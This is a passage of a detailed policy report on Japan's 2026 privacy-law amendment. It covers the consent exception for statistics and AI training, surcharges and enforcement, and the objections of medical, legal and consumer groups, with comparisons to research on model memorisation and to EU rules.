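The face-data rules cover measurements of features such as the eyes and nose that a business has converted into a code for identifying people. They do not cover ordinary photographs or crowd counts that identify no one. A shop that uses facial recognition must tell people who runs the system, why it is used, what features it records and how to make a request. People can ask the shop to stop using their face data even if it has done nothing unlawful, subject to some exceptions. Businesses can no longer supply face data under the opt-out system.

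For children under 16, businesses must generally seek consent from a parent or other legal representative, who also receives notices and makes requests. Businesses must prioritize the child's best interests. The government chose 16 partly because witnesses in Japanese civil trials take an oath from that age and because the EU's rules on children's consent use 16 as their upper limit.

The surcharge applies to four kinds of conduct:

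- supplying or using personal information for someone who is likely to use it for unlawful acts or unjust discrimination;
- acquiring personal information by deception or other improper means, then using it;
- giving personal data to a third party without the required consent;
- using or passing on data in breach of the statistical exception.

The PPC can order a surcharge only if the business failed to take due care, the conduct involved more than 1,000 people, and the harm to their rights was more than minor. The amount is based on what the business gained. If the company in the hospital example sold the patient records for ¥50 million, the starting point would be ¥50 million. The PPC increases the amount for repeat offenders and reduces it for businesses that report themselves.

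A supplier can also be liable. The government said a supplier might not have taken due care if it simply accepted a recipient's assurances and the recipient then used the data to profile individuals. The hospitals therefore have a reason to check what the company does after the transfer, even though they do not supervise it as they would a contractor. The surcharge does not cover failures to keep data secure. The government called the surcharge system a "small start" and said it would reconsider the scope and amounts in later reviews.

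The amendment also lets the PPC order a company to notify the people affected by a violation, and lets the PPC ask third parties such as cloud providers to help stop the violation.

### The supplementary resolutions and the PPC's rules

Both committees attached a supplementary resolution with 14 points. Five parliamentary groups proposed it in the lower house. The resolution asks the government to ensure that nobody can identify individuals by matching data, but warns against interpreting the exception so narrowly that it covers little in practice.

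The upper house resolution, from seven groups, calls for more detailed safeguards. It asks the government to consider the risk that AI models will identify people or infer sensitive facts about them. It also asks for the PPC to monitor companies' notices, including those of foreign companies, and to prioritize supervision of sensitive data used under the exception. Medical guidelines should explain how the exception fits with doctors' confidentiality and research ethics, according to the resolution. The upper house committee asked for a "proper" interpretation, whereas the lower house committee had warned against a narrow one.

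Both resolutions call for further study of profiling rules and collective lawsuits, and for more staff and money for the PPC. They are non-binding, but will probably influence the rules that implement the Act because the Act leaves so much to those rules.

The e-Gov Data Portal's *資料1 個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律 政令・規則等で定める事項の全体像(案)について* (2026) contains the PPC's August list of the matters that orders and rules must settle. On 1 October the PPC's secretariat presented draft thinking on the statistical exception, contractors and data breaches. The rules will specify which statistical work and AI development pose little enough risk, what notices must contain and how companies must publish them. The secretariat wants notices that are transparent and easy to search. Guidelines will explain when a developer "needs" particular data. The secretariat left surcharges and the rules against improper use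 for later meetings.

### How the headquarters' requests fared

The Act met several of the headquarters' requests on access to data, but few of its requests about institutions and penalties.

| Request in Digital Nippon 2024 | Position after the 2026 amendment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Let businesses combine pseudonymised data or supply them for analysis | Businesses can supply personal data for statistics and qualifying AI, without pseudonymising them first | Adopted in a broader form |
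| Ban restoration of the data | PPC rules will require safeguards, and the government treats wrongful restoration as improper acquisition | Partly adopted |
| Create clearer grounds for sharing, such as a contract or "legitimate reason" | A new exception covers contracts and uses that plainly match the person's wishes, but no general "legitimate reason" | Partly adopted |
| Clarify consent in emergencies | Consent is unnecessary where there is good reason not to seek it | Adopted |
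| Ease the sharing of information already public online | The new exception covers only statistics and qualifying AI | Partly adopted |
| Drop the provider-based test where recipients cannot identify anyone | No general change | Not adopted |
| Simplify the categories of information | The Act adds categories for face data and for contact information | Not adopted |
| Reduce the difference between hospitals and research institutions | The research exception covers hospitals | Adopted |
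| Consider special laws for health and other fields | The new exception is in the general law | Not adopted |
| Match breach duties to the level of risk | Companies can skip some notices to individuals, and the PPC is reviewing its reporting rules | Partly adopted |
| Reward privacy assessments and data protection officers | No specific reward, though good controls may help show due care | Not adopted |
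| Study surcharges further before deciding on them | The Act introduces surcharges for limited kinds of conduct | Not adopted |
| Study existing rights before allowing collective lawsuits | The Act leaves collective lawsuits out | Adopted |
| Consider separating privacy policy from enforcement | The PPC keeps both roles | Not adopted |

Some provisions closely match the headquarters' requests, which is the best evidence of its influence. The headquarters gave overseas bank transfers as an example in 2024, and they are now a standard example of the new contract exception. The headquarters had also questioned the PPC almost a year before the commission published the plan for statistical provision.

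But the PPC had begun its review, and its own hearings with outside organisations, before the headquarters published these requests. The commission and the headquarters could have heard the same complaints from businesses. In its January 2026 policy, the commission cited cabinet decisions and the government's data panel, but not the party's proposals. It also went ahead with surcharges after business groups objected, as Fumio Shimpo noted in *個人情報保護法の制度的課題と令和 7 年改正に向けた考察*. This suggests the commission kept considerable control over the bill, even if the party helped build support for looser consent rules.

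It is harder to explain why the bill leaves out collective lawsuits. The PPC recommended them in March 2025, then dropped them from the bill in January 2026. The headquarters and business groups wanted that result, but the commission gave other reasons. It cited the state of cooperation between the interested parties and unresolved questions about how consumer lawsuits would fit with a law that protects individual rights.

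## The privacy objections and the evidence on the disputed points

Most of the organisations that criticised the amendment also want researchers and companies to make better use of data. They object that identifiable records can now leave a hospital without the patient having a say or anyone independent having checked the recipient.

### What the critics object to

The Japan Medical Association (JMA), the main professional body for doctors, sent the PPC an opinion in March 2025, which it attached to its *医療等情報の利活用に関する日本医師会の見解* (2025). It pointed out that a doctor treating a patient can see earlier records on the national online system only after checking the patient's identity and getting consent. The JMA said the plan was very different from that practice because it might let a company receive named records for another purpose without the patient's consent. It called allowing such transfers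 on the basis of a published notice "extremely dangerous", because some recipients would not understand security. It also asked who would confirm that the results no longer corresponded to individuals, and who would be responsible if they did.

Medical researchers raised a related problem shortly before the bill passed. In the Japanese Medical Science Federation's *２０２６年 個人情報保護法改正案「統計・AI 例外（第 30 条の 2 第 5 項）」を懸念する意見書* (2026), the federation and the Japan Association for Medical Informatics objected that hospitals would have to judge for themselves whether a recipient could keep data safe. A surcharge imposed after a leak does not help the patients whose records were exposed. The two groups wanted the Act itself to require suppliers to minimise the data they hand over and recipients to protect it. The PPC secretariat's conditions on what suppliers must withhold have since partly addressed this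 request.

The Japan Federation of Democratic Medical Institutions (2026) warned that patients who doubt their records are safe may put off treatment or refuse to take part in research. It added that genetic information also affects relatives, and it feared profiling in hiring, insurance and lending. The exception does not cover the scoring of individuals, so that profiling could happen only if companies broke the rules unnoticed.

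The Japan Federation of Bar Associations puts the privacy objection in constitutional terms. In its 2026 opinion, *医療等情報の利活用の在り方に関する意見書*, it treats control over one's own information as part of the right to privacy. The opinion concerns a separate national system for health data, which the government may propose to parliament in 2027, but the principles apply here too. The federation does not insist on consent in every case. It would weigh the need for the data against the harm to the person, and would consider whether identifying details have been removed, whether the use has passed a review, and whether people can opt out. The statistical exception does not universally require any of these. The federation also wants a separate privacy law for medicine, which parliamentary committees requested when they approved the original APPI.

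Consumer groups and experts at first saw some logic in the proposal but wanted protection for people if something went wrong, according to the PPC's account in the Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform Council's *第10回データ利活用制度・システム検討会* (2025). Some consumer groups considered stronger penalties and compensation essential. A year later, the bill had a narrow surcharge and no provision for collective lawsuits. The Consumer Commission (2026), a government advisory body, recorded that nine consumer organisations had expressed "strong concern". The organisations noted that the PPC's own expert panel had treated surcharges as a way to take back improper gains and had thought surcharges could cover security failures.

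In parliament, the Centrist Reform Alliance, an opposition party in the lower house, pointed out that although the 2017 medical data law lets only certified operators collect identifiable medical records, the general privacy law will now let any company that meets the conditions receive them. The government replied that the two laws have different aims and that requiring certification would discourage data use, according to Watanabe's *個人情報保護法ニュース No.19* (2026). This reply explains the choice but does not show that uncertified companies will be as careful as certified ones. Akira Nagatsuma, a lawmaker in the Alliance, accused Digital Minister Hisashi Matsumoto of doing whatever businesses told him, according to FACTA's *「個情法」改悪* (2026).

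Five groups opposed the bill in the upper house committee: the Communist Party, the Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito, Sanseito and Okinawa no Kaze. Shimbun Akahata's *個人情報保護法改定案が可決* (2026), from the Communist Party's newspaper, reports that the Communist lawmaker Mikishi Daimon said the bill eroded the principle of consent and did nothing to restrain profiling. The office of Ryo Koriyama (2026), a Constitutional Democrat, warned in a briefing of a shift towards data flows without the individual's involvement. Sanseito, a nationalist party, worried about digital sovereignty and economic security. Like Matsumoto, who supported the bill, it feared Japan becoming a digital colony.

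According to the headline of Yuasa (2026), *｢個人情報保護法改正｣でAI開発は進むが･･･"本人の同意なし"でデータ利用*, AI development will advance but the risks of privacy violations and crime will grow. Harumichi Yuasa, who heads a graduate school of governance at Meiji University, notes a persistent view that difficulty collecting training data has contributed to Japan's lag in AI.

These objections stem from a disagreement about what privacy law protects. Hiromitsu Takagi, a researcher at a national institute, told the government's data panel that the danger lies in decisions made about people on the basis of an evaluation, not in producing information itself. On that view, training that leads to no decision about a patient does the patient little harm. The lawyer Ryoji Mori disagreed at the panel's April 2025 meeting. He argued that people face a serious risk as soon as others learn what they would rather keep private,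 and that choosing how one's data is used has value in itself. Mori accepted exceptions, such as Japan's compulsory cancer registry. He also thought privacy rules were politically easier to loosen than copyright, because copyright holders include large media companies, while ordinary people rarely know that a change is coming.

### Uga's support for the exception and criticism of enforcement

Katsuya Uga, an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo and a leading scholar of administrative law, agrees with the government about consent and with its critics about enforcement. In BUSINESS LAWYERS's *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), he said that developers who scrape the web can hardly avoid collecting sensitive information, that asking everyone concerned for consent is unrealistic, and that the most conscientious companies hesitate most. He also said that requiring consent to provide personal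 data to third parties is a real constraint on companies that train on large datasets.

Uga welcomed the easier conditions for PPC orders and the new criminal penalties, but regretted that the surcharge is so narrow. A company can save money by neglecting security, undercut its competitors and then leak its customers' data without having to pay the surcharge. He noted that the EU and China set their maximum penalties partly as a share of a company's turnover, so companies have to consider the risk of a much larger penalty.

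Uga was also disappointed that the bill left out collective lawsuits. Business groups feared a flood of weak cases, but he said experience did not support that fear. Approved consumer groups bring about five injunction suits a year under existing consumer law, and about one suit a year to establish a company's liability to a group of consumers. When a 2015 amendment gave people a clearer right to sue over their own data, businesses predicted a similar flood, which never came. These numbers are good evidence against the fear of abuse, but they also suggest that collective lawsuits alone would catch few violations.

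### Is a trained model like a statistic?

The Personal Information Protection Commission's case for the exception, set out in *個人情報保護法の制度的課題に対する考え方について* (2025), depends on comparing AI training to compiling statistics. The comparison is fair in one respect, because developers of a diagnostic model want patterns shared by many patients. But nobody can inspect a model's billions of numerical settings the way they can check a table of averages for a cell that describes only two people.

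Expert witnesses told parliament that training a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, does not anonymise the training data. The government answered that the exception requires results even more general than anonymised information, so the risk of identifying anyone was extremely low. This answer describes the standard a model must meet but does not show how many real models meet it.

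Research gives some support to each side. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated that such models can store about 3.6 bits of information per parameter. As the training data outgrew that capacity, the models memorised less about individual examples and relied more on general patterns. This supports the government's view for very large datasets.

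However, a model with a low average rate of memorisation can still hold near-complete copies of particular items. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that the largest models had not memorised most of the books they tested, but that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few famous ones almost entirely. This result doesn't carry over directly to medicine, because famous books appear many times online, whereas a patient's scan may appear once in a dataset.

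Models can also infer personal facts they never memorised. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models real Reddit users' posts and asked them to guess details such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time. Removing sensitive records from the training data would not prevent this, because the model infers these details from text it receives later.

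Differential privacy, one of the techniques lawmakers discussed, offers a precise version of the claim that a model does not depend on any one person. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A training method M satisfies the standard if, for every set of possible outcomes S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect the result, and a smaller ε means a stricter limit. At ε = 0.1, including the record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11%. Developers achieve this by adding random noise during training, which usually makes the model less accurate, especially for rare diseases. The Act does not require differential privacy.

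The PPC took a stricter position on training data in June 2023, when it told OpenAI to collect less sensitive information and to delete any it found, or make it unidentifiable, before creating a training dataset. The PPC was applying the old consent rule, so the warning does not contradict the amendment, but it shows that the PPC considered such cleaning a reasonable demand. Independent tests of models trained under the exception, with published results for rare cases as well as averages, would do the most to resolve the dispute.

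### Does consent hold back Japanese developers?

Companies find consent difficult. An NTT Data manager told the government panel in April 2025 about several that wanted to share data. A life insurer did not know what kind of consent would be clear enough. A retail group feared that customers would leave if it asked again for permission to combine its companies' records. An education company had received complaints from people who had forgotten that they agreed years earlier. These examples concern data sharing in general rather than AI training, but a developer who needs old records from several companies would face the same problems.

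In medicine, the alternatives to consent also have drawbacks. INNERVISION (2024), a medical imaging magazine, explained that researchers cannot match one patient's anonymised records across hospitals, but a model that predicts how a disease develops may need that combined history.

Tomohiro Kuroda, a professor at Kyoto University Hospital who works on medical data, gave parliament the opposite view. He said researchers did not need named records to develop new treatments, according to Shimbun Akahata's *許されぬ本人同意抜きの提供* (2026). He expected the amendment to make patients and hospitals distrustful, slow the use of data and leave Japan further behind in AI. His testimony is stronger evidence against sending names than against waiving consent, because a hospital could remove the names and still share the records without asking patients.

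Some AI development was already possible under the certified medical data scheme. By August 2025, the JMA's certified operator had collected electronic records on about 2.25 million people and had contracts with 94 medical institutions. The JMA listed 13 projects that had used the data, nine of them by private companies. One company was working on generative AI for a healthcare system, and another was building a model to predict people's health. Thirteen projects is a small number for so many records. The JMA argues that record systems need common formats first, which suggests that data quality is part of the problem.

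Japan's "information banks" were companies that managed people's data and shared it with other businesses on agreed terms. Only eight obtained certification, and by April 2025 they had closed their services. A communications ministry official explained that customers saw little benefit, while large companies could offer similar services without certification. Supporters of the exception can cite this as a failure of sharing based on individual choice, but it also shows that a legal way to obtain data does not guarantee a worthwhile product.

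The evidence supports the view that consent requirements are an obstacle for medical AI and for scraping by cautious companies. It does not show that consent matters more than money, computing power or data quality, and Japan is far behind the United States in AI investment. The notices that companies must publish under the exception will provide better evidence after 2028, because researchers will be able to count the projects and ask developers whether each one could have gone ahead under the old law.

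### Could people opt out?

In *Japan Relaxes Data Protection Rules to Accelerate AI Innovation*, Sim reports that Matsumoto said Japan would face "a very big obstacle" to developing and using AI without a change in the law. This is an argument against keeping the old consent rule, but it has little bearing on an opt-out, under which a hospital could supply everyone's records except those of patients who objected.

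Japan already has such a system. Under the 2017 medical data law, hospitals notify patients and may pass identifiable records to a certified operator unless the patient refuses. The JMA's operator reports an opt-out rate of about 0.1%. If the same share of patients refused in the lung cancer example, with one scan each, the developer would lose about 300 of 300,000 scans.

Such a small loss would hardly harm a model. But the low rate does not prove that patients approve, because some may not have read or understood the notice. People may also trust a certified operator linked to the doctors' association more than an unfamiliar company. The JMA also has an interest, since it runs one of the schemes that the exception will compete with.

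Opt-out rates can be much higher. By early 2019 about 2.5 million Australians, or one in ten, had opted out of My Health Record, the national health record system. In England, more than a million people opted out of sharing their health data over about a month in 2021, during a dispute over a plan to collect records from family doctors. The Japanese Medical Science Federation cites both countries as a warning about moving too fast. At Australia's rate, the cancer project would lose 30,000 scans. The model might also become less reliable if older people or those with stigmatised illnesses opted out more often.

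A hospital has its current patients' contact details, but writing to people it treated long ago would be costly, and some will have moved or died. A company scraping millions of web pages usually cannot contact the people mentioned on them. The bar federation wants individual notices for medical data but does not want hospitals to handle refusals, because of the workload and because patients may find it hard to say no to their doctor. A central register of refusals could solve both problems, but it would take time to build and would need a cut-off date, because removing one person's influence from a finished model is hard.

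An opt-out therefore looks workable for planned transfers of medical records, but much less so for scraping. A trial with clear individual notices would show how many patients refuse and whether leaving out their records makes a model less accurate. An opinion poll would also help if pollsters asked separately about named and pseudonymised records and told respondents who would receive them.

### Can the PPC police the conditions?

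The PPC has about 240 staff to supervise the whole privacy law, and Uga doubts that they can catch every violation. The PPC has rarely issued orders. Under the old law, it could normally do so only if a company had ignored a formal recommendation without good reason and serious harm to someone's rights was imminent. It could skip the recommendation in an emergency, but Uga counts only one emergency order in 20 years.

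That record partly reflects the old law. The amendment allows an ordinary order when serious harm is likely, and an emergency order when it is imminent. Uga wanted to go further and drop the recommendation stage altogether, because personal data is very difficult to delete once it has spread online. He also wanted the PPC to be able to give orders to cloud providers and search engines that help a violation continue. The Act only lets it make requests to them.

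The PPC and journalists can start from the public notices, but these cannot show whether a recipient has secretly used records to rank job applicants. The supplier could check, but hospitals have little experience of auditing AI companies. Detection is especially important because the basic surcharge only takes back what a company gained. A company that makes ¥50 million from misusing data and has a one in five chance of getting caught faces an expected surcharge of ¥10 million. The surcharge alone is therefore a weak deterrent, though reputational damage and possible criminal penalties would also discourage misuse.

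The government left security failures out of the surcharge because they range from deliberate neglect to honest mistakes and because, officials said, it would be hard to calculate how much a company had saved. That difficulty is real, but it arises because the surcharge is based on gains, and a penalty based on turnover would avoid it. Keidanren warned the panel in 2025 that surcharges and injunctions could deter companies from using data. It also complained in its *「個人情報保護法の制度的課題に対する考え方（案）について」に対する意見* (2025) that the PPC had left most practical details to later rules.

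The PPC can have surcharge orders delivered to foreign companies through consulates, but the government admitted that collecting the money would be difficult if a company has no assets in Japan. The PPC's capacity will become clearer once the exception is in force, particularly if it publishes how many recipients it inspects and how it discovers violations. On its own, a low number of surcharges could mean either that companies are complying or that the PPC is failing to detect violations.

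### Does the exception fit EU rules and the idea of trust?

The EU does not always require consent for AI training either. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a developer can rely on a "legitimate interest" if people's rights do not outweigh it, though health data need a further legal ground. Article 89 allows some looser rules for data used for statistics, with safeguards such as data minimisation. The Japanese Medical Science Federation argues that Article 89 does not extend to AI, and that Japan's version leaves too many safeguards to guidelines. Under the GDPR's recitals, statistical results are also not used for decisions about a particular person. A diagnostic model would be hard to fit into that description, because doctors use it to make such decisions.

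The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in December 2024 that whether a trained model is anonymous must be judged case by case. To qualify, the likelihood of obtaining personal data from the model must be insignificant. In principle, this is close to the Japanese requirement that a model no longer correspond to particular people. The practical difference will depend on how much proof each regulator demands.

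For medical data, the closest comparison is the European Health Data Space, a system for sharing health records that EU lawmakers approved in 2025. According to the Japanese bar federation, the system allows medical AI to be trained without individual consent, but a public body must first approve each use. Patients can opt out, data users work in a secure environment, and the law forbids uses such as marketing and setting insurance premiums. Japan will let companies start sooner and with less paperwork, but it will rely far more on the supplier and on punishing violations afterwards.

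The EU is also loosening its approach. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposals of November 2025 would confirm that AI development can be a legitimate interest, while giving people an unconditional right to object. They would also exempt sensitive data that remained in a training set despite a developer's efforts to avoid and remove them. Uga cited the omnibus as a sign that Europe is moving in a similar direction. The comparison is good for web scraping but weaker for a hospital that deliberately supplies medical histories, and Japanese adults have no equivalent right to object.

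The medical federation fears that the EU could withdraw its recognition of Japanese data protection across a wide range of fields. According to the federation, Japan previously narrowed its research exception and wrote security duties into the law to win that recognition for medical research. The EU requires essentially equivalent protection but does not require identical rules, so the exception would not necessarily end the recognition. The government also says the amendment does not relax the rules on sending data abroad.

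Japan could reduce the risk by excluding data received from the EU, because the 2019 arrangement already includes extra rules for such data. Japanese patients would then have less protection in their own country than Europeans whose records were sent there. That would be awkward for a government that promotes "trust" as the condition for free data flows. The European Commission's next review of the arrangement should show how much the difference matters to the EU, especially if the PPC has finished its rules by then.
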